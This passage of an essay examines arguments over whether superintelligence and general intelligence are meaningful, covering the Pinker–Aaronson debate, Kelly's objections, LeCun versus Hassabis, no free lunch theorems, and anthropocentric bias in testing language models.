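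Katja Grace, who wrote the Go page, had explained in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) why similar brains need not mean that AI will cross the human range quickly. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon, but an inventor whose own first car does two miles an hour is still about two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. Similarly, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a less intelligent person has nearly the same design as a genius, with more faults in it. People would then vary widely in ability however hard it was to improve on the design. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI became more capable than a dead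 person years ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

Alexander also tried the explanation that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences between people are huge. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score at a steady rate, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein's at the same rate. Hofstadter would then have been right about where to put Einstein. But this wouldn't be entirely reassuring, because evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to humans quite quickly. Alexander concluded that intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb mostly needs more hydrogen.

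He also suspected that board games exaggerate how wide the range is. He describes a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second. People who are bad at chess may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way. If so, they play about as badly as anyone can, and their play is little evidence of what their brains can do at other things.

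Some crossings since then have been much faster. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) tracks AI's results in increasingly difficult school mathematics competitions. In 2024 a model first matched the students who qualify for the American invitational exam, roughly one in 600 of their age group. In July 2026 two systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the post estimates one American in eight million could do. AI crossed this range in two years, though it is only the upper part of the human range. By then AI had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which no human mathematician had settled. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. Forty or fifty years is therefore a poor estimate for the next crossing.

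Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the idiot's level to Einstein's. He did not withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein, and the crossing times cannot refute it, because AI Impacts' page on the human range leaves that question aside. Go gives some evidence for his claim. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind announced in October 2017 won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. In draughts, however, programs reached perfect play in 2007, 13 years after they overtook people, and no future system can do better against a perfect opponent. The room above the best humans therefore varies from task to task, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is little in forecasting and persuasion.

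### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Steven Pinker thinks it is a mistake to ask how much smarter than humans something could be, because there is no single thing called intelligence that it could have more of. He makes this case in an essay published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), which also includes Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply.

Pinker complains that people define artificial general intelligence either circularly, as being "smarter than humans in every way", or as a mystical power to solve any problem. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In basketball, for example, whether a strategy is clever depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and it may also depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences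 as there are goals and environments. He expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on the exchange, noticed a gap in this argument. Pinker's example shows that no single strategy is clever everywhere, but a good player can work out one strategy for the professional game and another for the college game, and can also drive a car and look after children. If one system can produce good strategies for many goals, it makes sense to ask how many goals the system can handle and how well.

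Aaronson admits he cannot define superintelligence and instead offers an example he expects nearly everyone to accept. Imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. It could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, which is possible in principle if thinking is a form of computation. Aaronson then adds a von Neumann, a Ramanujan, a Jane Austen and a Steven Pinker, all equally fast, along with thousands of copies. He says these minds would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth, and that whether anyone can build something like them is an engineering question.

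Aaronson generalises from human beings, but he does so validly. He reasons from what one brain has done to what a physical system can do, and adds only speed and numbers. His argument doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence that starts with mice.

Pinker replied that current AI is not heading towards a copy of Einstein. That is true but beside the point, since Aaronson had offered the copy only to show that superintelligence is possible. Pinker also said that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". For example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker doubts that we would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds. This is a fair warning against assuming that genius in one field carries over to others, but a machine that did a decade of Einstein's physics in a few days would still be extraordinary.

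Pinker's mathematical reply is more interesting. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so he thinks a constant speed-up would hardly matter. Suppose each theory is a string of binary digits and a scientist has to try all of them. Every extra digit doubles the number of strings, so ten extra digits multiply it by 1,024. In the time a slow searcher takes to try every theory of up to 50 digits, one about a thousand times faster can try every theory of up to 60. If the true theory is 200 digits long, neither has any chance of finding it.

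Aaronson replied that this argument contained a "switcheroo". Einstein had some way of finding promising theories without trying every possible one, and the simulation of him would have it too. It would also run a thousand times faster. Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a thousandth of that is less than four days.

I think Aaronson wins this exchange, although a repaired version of Pinker's objection survives.

 

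If each discovery took twice as long as the one before, even with Einstein's shortcuts, a thousandfold speed-up would yield only about ten more discoveries. Aaronson accepts that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, but calls this a radical position that nobody should adopt by default.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagines a mediocre scientist from 1910, who rejects relativity, atoms and Darwin, thinking a thousand times faster. Such a scientist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepts that a faster Einstein would have written his 1905 papers within a day and finished general relativity within about a week, but he doubts that anyone can say how much more Einstein would have achieved.

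Einstein's career offers some evidence on this, as the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons pointed out. *Einstein-Years* recalls that Einstein, who lived to 76, spent his last decades looking for a unified theory and made no useful progress. His background, temperament and interests suited certain problems, and the blogger blames the lack of progress on physics eventually needing something else, rather than on old age. Even a very great physicist given a thousand years would probably stop making progress at some point.

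That is a good objection to one fast Einstein, but the blogger then defends Aaronson's conclusion. Many physicists working over a century produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone would not have produced in the same time. An AI that simulated a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, would not run out of ideas in the same way, though it would cost far more to build and run. The argument also works against Davis's objection, since real scientific communities make progress even though they contain plenty of mediocre people.

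### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Pinker's last reply was that science depends on experiments, and that the physical world limits how fast particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials can produce data. Kevin Kelly (2017) had made the same objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so anyone who wants to know how cells age has to wait.

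A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which the researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If they think a thousand times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the project still takes four years. It finishes only 2.5 times as fast, and it would do no better if the thinking took no time at all. In general, if experiments take up a fraction *e* of the original time and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

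1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*) / *k*),

which can never exceed 1/*e*. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *k* at 1,000, a project that is half experiment goes about twice as fast, and one that is 1% experiment goes about 91 times as fast.

This limit would apply to any mind, but the formula assumes that the faster researchers run the same experiments in the same order. If better planning showed that half of the experiments were unnecessary, the project in the example would take two years instead of four. Researchers with enough laboratories could also run several experiments at once, although some, such as a trial that follows patients for five years, would take just as long.

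Existing data is sometimes enough for a new discovery. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, but Mateus Araújo, commenting on the Pinker–Aaronson exchange, dates the physics that Einstein needed for special relativity to 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. A fast enough thinker could have found special relativity in those years without any new experiments. The need for new experiments therefore limits progress severely in medicine, less in theoretical physics and hardly at all in mathematics. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure every disease in a week, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could exist.

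### Meaningless or merely impossible

The debate resumed a month later, when the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends the statistical validity of *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and *g* captures what the scores have in common. She asked why that scale couldn't extend some way beyond the cleverest human.

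Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and does not explain how minds work. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but knowing this doesn't teach anyone how to build a supercar. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. This is a strong point against one common picture of superintelligence, because abilities that correlate in humans need not correlate in a machine.

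Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which we can define and would recognise if we saw them, but which come from human imagination and not from any understanding of how things work. Aaronson noticed that this was a new claim. A square circle is incoherent because nothing could count as one, whereas a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible. If Pinker now groups superintelligence with perpetual motion, he is claiming that it cannot exist, and no longer that the idea is meaningless.

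The new claim needs evidence. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, but Pinker names no law that a much better thinker than von Neumann would break. The facts about evolution also make it odd to assume that the human brain is near the limit of how intelligent a physical system can be, though they don't prove that anyone can build a better thinker.

### The charge turned round

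Pinker also accused believers in superintelligence of generalising from the human case, for example by imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". The accusation is fair against those who do imagine this, but Aaronson replied that the worry about superintelligence does not depend on it. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. A powerful AI could endanger humans in the same way if its goals merely differed from ours.

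Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks the scale of intelligence is itself anthropocentric, a leftover of the old ladder of life that ranked other animals below humans. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly says human minds occupy a corner of the space of all possible minds.

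He sets out five claims against what he calls the myth of superhuman AI:

1. Because intelligence has many dimensions, it means nothing to call a machine smarter than a human.
2. No mind is general-purpose, whether it belongs to a person or to an AI.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

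The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the first claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. Russell also thinks the standard is too strict. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning we couldn't call humans smarter than chimpanzees.

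*There are no free lunches*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, accepts much of Kelly's argument. It agrees that no mind can solve every problem and that silicon may well be an inefficient way to copy human thought, but argues that an AI does not have to be infinite or humanlike to outdo people at predicting and influencing the world. Kelly argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing very well, and Hoel supports this with a "no free lunch" principle. The paper replies that brains devote resources to many things a machine doesn't need, such as surviving infections and getting along with others, and that an engineer could use those resources elsewhere. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which would be strange if each ability came at the expense of the rest.

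Under the fourth claim, Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He is right that finite quantities have limits, but those limits need not be close to the human level. The speed of light, for example, is finite but far greater than the speed of a horse. We could be at the maximum, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, since hunting, gossip and the width of the pelvis shaped the human brain.

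Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of AI's abilities growing exponentially, but this claim is now out of date. Epoch AI finds acceleration on several measures, including the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On Epoch AI's logarithmic plot, the recent trend is steeper than the earlier one, which means that this length is doubling faster than before. Kelly's fifth claim, about experiments, has held up best.

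In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the usual picture in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They call it anthropocentric to make our own pattern of strengths the standard, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. We learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and another species might have built its scale around different abilities.

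They distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, from "strange intelligence", which does not. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and poor in another, and may combine brilliant insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. They expect AI to remain strange because its architecture and history are so different from ours. They also expect people to keep some advantages over even very capable machines. That prediction is less secure than the rest of their case, because a machine with a different design will probably have different weaknesses but could still outperform us even at what it does worst.

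### Claims that do not need a ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main technical point is that combining many abilities into one score requires choosing how much each counts, and that different reasonable choices give different answers. Suppose a person scores 60, 50 and 70 on three tasks, and a machine scores 95, 90 and 40. If the tasks count equally, the machine averages 75 and the person 60. If the third task counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the person gets 67 and the machine 50.5, so there is no fact about which of them is smarter overall.

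Suppose the machine then improves to 75 on the third task. It now beats the person on all three, so it comes out ahead however one weights them. "Smarter than a human" then has a clear meaning for those tasks, even without a single scale. "Far smarter" means the margins are large, which people can judge task by task. Whatever intelligence is, a chess engine that wins every game against the world champion is far better at chess.

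The definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding the best humans across most cognitive tasks is harder to defend, because "most" depends on what counts as one task and which tasks are on the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no neutral list exists, but for many purposes people don't need one. Someone who wants to know whether AI could replace human workers should list the things people do for a living, and someone who fears losing control to AI should list the skills that matter for gaining power. Both lists centre on human concerns, but that doesn't make them biased, because the questions are about human concerns too.

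Any argument that needs the distances on Yudkowsky's line to be real fails. "As far above us as we are above ants" has no definite meaning until someone names the abilities and says how to measure them. The idea that AI must pass through a roughly humanlike stage before it can surpass people also fails. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, warn that anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

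The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be measured as a single quantity. Good's argument does not need such a quantity. It needs only the ability to design better AI, which researchers can measure by how much better the resulting systems perform on a fixed set of tasks. Concluding that such a system would also be a brilliant politician or general requires a further argument, because talent in one field is some evidence of talent in another among people, and simply assuming the same of machines means generalising from humans.

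## Whether anything can be generally intelligent

Like Kelly, who claimed that no mind is general-purpose, Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* quotes him as saying that we seem general to ourselves only because the problems we can grasp are the ones we can think of, and that there are many others we cannot imagine.

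Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

The charge of anthropocentrism usually comes from people who expect a great deal of AI and use it to dispute claims about AI's limits. LeCun instead uses it to argue that no mind of any kind can be generally intelligent, which is itself a claim about limits.

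### What the two men mean by "general"

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate, however pointless or chaotic. Hassabis doesn't claim that people have this ability and, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says that human brains and today's large AI models qualify because they are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

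This standard is too easy to meet. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, but a cheap laptop with enough storage can run any program too, and nobody thinks that makes the laptop intelligent. Running a supplied program is also much easier than learning, which consists of working out from examples which program is needed.

Hassabis's better evidence is what people have done. LeCun had said on the podcast that humans are terrible at chess because they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search the possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun is right about memory, but as Sullivan notes, many researchers answer that one can be a generalist without being the best at everything. A decathlete might lose all ten events to specialists and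 still be a better all-round athlete than any of them.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in a February 2026 position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They are willing to grant that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but they say this misses the point, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. We feel general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them."

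That last remark is a debunking argument of the kind Kahane analyses. People would feel generally intelligent whether or not they had enormous blind spots, so the feeling is no evidence that they are. This undercuts the belief that people are generally intelligent but doesn't show that it is false. For that, LeCun needs an argument about what brains can and cannot do, and he has offered two.

### Counting what a brain can compute

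Both arguments appear in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun treats each fibre as either active or inactive and asks how many ways there are to sort the resulting patterns into "yes" and "no". With two fibres there are four patterns, and since each pattern can get either answer, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting them. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 301,030 zeros. The number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to *that* power. (In the interview LeCun gives the number of patterns as the number of functions, a slip that makes his case look weaker than it is.)

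If a complete description of a brain's wiring took 10^16 bits, there could be at most 2^(10^16) different brains, each sorting the patterns in its own way. The exponent in that number has 17 digits, while the exponent in the total number of possible ways to sort the patterns has about 301,030. LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized."

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical object. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern, so computing one requires storing a separate answer for each input, and the visible universe has far too few atoms to hold the list. By this standard, a data centre the size of a continent would also be ridiculously specialised. The standard doesn't help us compare a person, a pocket calculator and any possible superintelligence, because it puts them all in the same category.

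In his other argument, LeCun imagines a surgeon who cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed way. All the information still reaches the brain, but he is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. This works because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong together, but the device sends the signals from those points to distant parts of the cortex.

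This is a much better example, because the shuffled signal contains plenty of structure that some other learner could use. It shows that human vision is specialised, but it shows less about human intelligence, because a scientist who recorded the shuffled signals could notice which fibres tend to be active at the same time, infer that they come from neighbouring points, and write a program to put the picture back together. People have often got around the limits of their senses like this, as when physicists discovered radio waves, which nobody can see.

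LeCun thinks there may be structure that we would never find. We can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, and we call the rest of what its molecules are doing heat. He says it is "very possible" that those motions have a strong structure we are not wired to perceive. He may be right, but he offers no evidence.

### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, the source of the phrase Hoel borrowed for his principle about trade-offs. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, a program that looks for the highest point in a landscape by walking uphill does no better, on average over all possible landscapes, than one that walks downhill or picks points at random. Wolpert had already published similar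 theorems about learning from examples, and a very small case can show how those work.

An unknown rule assigns yes or no to each of three points, A, B and C, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the answers at A and B and has to guess the answer at C. One learner, the Conformist, guesses whichever answer it has seen more often, or yes if there is a tie. Another, the Contrarian, always guesses the opposite of the Conformist.

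| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (hidden) | Conformist guesses | Contrarian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
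| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. A cleverer learner would do no better, because the rows come in pairs that agree on A and B and differ on C. Any guess about C based on A and B is right in one row of each pair and wrong in the other.

The result depends entirely on the average treating all eight rules as equally likely. If they are, the answers at A and B contain no information about C, as if someone had tossed a coin for each point. No learner can then predict C better than chance, so all learners do equally badly.

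Suppose instead that the two rules that give the same answer everywhere are more likely, with a probability of 1/4 each, while the other six have 1/12 each. A learner's expected score is the sum of the probabilities of the rules on which it guesses correctly. The Conformist now scores 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and the Contrarian scores 1/3. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the general version of this sum as a measure of how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the world it works in.

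But a world could also favour change. If the likelier pair of rules were yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, the Contrarian would score 2/3. Wolpert therefore insists that pointing out that the real world isn't uniformly random is not enough to escape the theorem. To justify choosing one learner over another, one has to say what structure the world has and show that the learner fits it.

### Whether the world is like that

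Wolpert and Macready wrote that problems are certainly not all equally likely in practice, and Wolpert says the theorems are in no way a recommendation to assume they are.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the answers of any problem in the set among its inputs always gives another problem in the set. The set of real landscapes is not closed in this way, because cutting a map of the Alps into tiny squares and rearranging them at random does not produce a map of a real place. Igel and Toussaint think that the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

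Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the world's structure makes real data simple, meaning that they have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten binary digits or more. If all datasets were equally likely, almost none would be compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets and succeeded with most of them, often by a wide margin.

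They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns well outside the field they were designed for. They gave image-recognition networks tables of data, such as airline delays, and treated each entry as a pixel. Neighbouring entries have no special connection, yet the researchers could prove that the networks would generalise well to new cases. This is relevant to LeCun's shuffled optic nerve because he compares the wiring of the visual cortex to this type of network. A learner built for one kind of structure may perform much worse without that structure but still be useful.

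Wolpert would not regard this as a way round his theorem. In his view, people who prefer hypotheses with short programs have assumed a particular kind of world, and a learner that suits that world will of course do well in it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the same assumption as a very modest one, since it requires only that the world has some structure, of whatever kind. Wolpert is right that this is still an assumption, but if generality requires nothing more, it requires little, because everybody who learns from experience assumes something similar. A person who refused to would have no more reason to expect tomorrow's bread to nourish them than to poison them.

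LeCun's point about blind spots has some force here. Researchers test datasets that somebody thought worth collecting, often because they expected to find a pattern. The compressibility of these datasets is good evidence about the problems people care about, but weaker evidence about everything else in nature. This difference matters when asking whether a mind could understand everything, but not when asking whether one machine could do all the work that people do.

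The theorem does establish a principled limit. Unless we assume something about the world, we cannot expect any learner to beat chance on cases it has not seen, and no learner is better than all others on every possible problem. This holds for brains, computers and anything else that learns. A machine could still beat every human at every task that anyone will ever set. People would then have to do better than the machine on the remaining problems taken together, but almost all of those are patternless noise that nobody will ever meet, so the machine's worse performance on them would not matter in practice.

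### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal. They require a definition of the goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find that popular definitions fail this test. They argue that definitions covering everything computable are not feasible, citing the no free lunch theorem. They consider definitions based on what humans can do inconsistent, because these call a narrow range of abilities "general".

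The theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues' first complaint if the definition requires a system to be the best at everything. They then restate the complaint in terms of energy, saying that a fixed supply divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. That is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready count only how many points an algorithm has examined, not how much computation it uses. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others, but Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common and do harm when they compete.

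Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that specialising can be worthwhile. Yet they accept that a broader system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Its users would then have a single system that does both jobs.

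They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement goal. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. The measure is how fast the system learns new skills.

This asks for more than most definitions of AGI do. Chen and colleagues required only that a system could do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* had also found it odd that LeCun, in earlier statements, denied that AGI could exist but expected machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree about the word "general", but not about whether machines will overtake us. They also disagree about when and how that will happen, which no theorem about averages over all possible problems can settle.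 Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, while LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

The proposed measure also faces a difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised for any single score of intelligence. If one system learns chess faster and another learns plumbing faster, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues say that "utility" should decide which tasks matter, but they leave its definition to others. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. A test of learning speed also needs a list of tasks, although a sample might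 be enough.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is actually any good at chess. They answer that he is good only by human standards. A modern computer beats him easily, and writing a program that does so is no longer very hard. They conclude that our admiration for him illustrates our "human centric biases".

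The chess example is a useful reminder that the best human can be far from the best possible, but the word "objectively" is a problem. Calling someone good at chess always involves a comparison, and comparing Carlsen with the best computers is no more objective than comparing him with other people. One could instead compare him with all possible ways of choosing a move, in the spirit of LeCun's count of functions. Almost all of those play more or less at random and would lose badly to Carlsen, so by that standard he is astonishingly good. The paper compares human generality with everything possible and human chess with the strongest programs, and both unflattering results come from the choice of comparison.

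The paper therefore uses the charge of anthropocentrism to support both the claim that nothing is truly general and the expectation that machines can go far beyond us. The charge adds little to either. The no free lunch theorem holds whether or not people overrate themselves. We know that Carlsen's play is not the best possible because chess programs beat him, and before such programs existed, a remark about human bias could not have shown it. Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people equate human intelligence with generality to flatter themselves. They may be right, but they offer no evidence. LeCun's opponents also have a less vain reason for calling people general, which is that people keep learning to do things for which evolution never prepared them.

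The paper is weakest on this last point. It says that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and poorly outside it. Yet people fly helicopters and do quantum mechanics, which nobody evolved to do. These activities surely reuse older abilities, such as hand-eye coordination and a knack for patterns. But if the range we evolved for includes whatever people can manage by reusing old abilities, it includes everything people have ever learned, and no human achievement could count against the claim. To make the claim testable, LeCun and his colleagues would have to name in advance some learnable, useful skill that people could not acquire even with instruments and years of practice.

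## Whether a failed test shows a missing ability

Many claims about AI's limits begin when a model fails a test and the tester concludes that it lacks the ability being tested. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf argue that testers often draw this conclusion too quickly, and that psychologists are more careful about drawing it when they test humans.

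The objection relies on a distinction between performance and competence that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is how well a system does on a task, and competence is its capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, while a student who knows the material but panics in the exam is competent but performs badly. Researchers who study language models often check whether a model that succeeds lacks competence, for example because it has memorised the answers, but they seldom check whether a model that fails is competent.

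Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. The cause may instead be an auxiliary factor, which is something other than the tested ability that lowers the score. They suspect that this bias comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. Researchers can check a charge of auxiliary oversight by experiment, unlike a charge of vanity. A second bias, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model which succeeds by a method unlike ours lacks real competence, however well it does.

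### Grammar with and without practice

The most familiar auxiliary factors are extra demands that a test makes. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested in two ways whether language models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better English, and they checked which sentence the models assigned the higher probability. The models often did better on the probability check. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it.

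A harder grammatical test led to a dispute about whether the comparison with humans was fair. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject-verb pair (man, holds) sits inside another (keys, are). *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb. Without the words "near the cabinet", GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. With such a phrase, it was wrong more than half the time when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. In an earlier experiment in Italian, people had also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance.

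Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, he gave language models a few examples in their prompt, to match the help that people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on humans. Lampinen also looked at people's first few attempts at the difficult structures. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), they seemed to perform near chance on these, even after their training.

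This undercuts the claim that humans have an ability for nested grammar that language models lack. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 already had the ability, because the model may have learned it from the examples. But the original result was already strange evidence of a missing ability, because the score was below chance. A model that knew nothing about verbs would get half of them right by guessing. A model that does worse must be following a misleading pattern, and Lakretz and colleagues found that all their models were biased towards the plural.

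### The shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle like this one, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West answered in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training data, so they wrote new ones using an invented alphabet that begins *x y l k w*.

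Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people and three GPT models. Some of their alphabets had two to twenty letters out of place, and others replaced letters with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% of the simplest puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabets became less familiar. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar fall for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

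In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the failures on an auxiliary factor, counting. They said that a solver has to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it used code to look up the positions without being told to. It got 70 of 120 puzzles right, about the same rate as people, and did equally well with a second, unpublished alphabet. Nearly half of its mistakes followed a valid but less abstract rule, as many human mistakes do.

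GPT-4's errors on puzzles that required skipping a letter support their explanation. It got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap. But the run with code let GPT-4 reason at length before answering, as well as count, while the prompt in the comparison run told it to give only the answer and no explanation. The improvement may have come partly from that difference.

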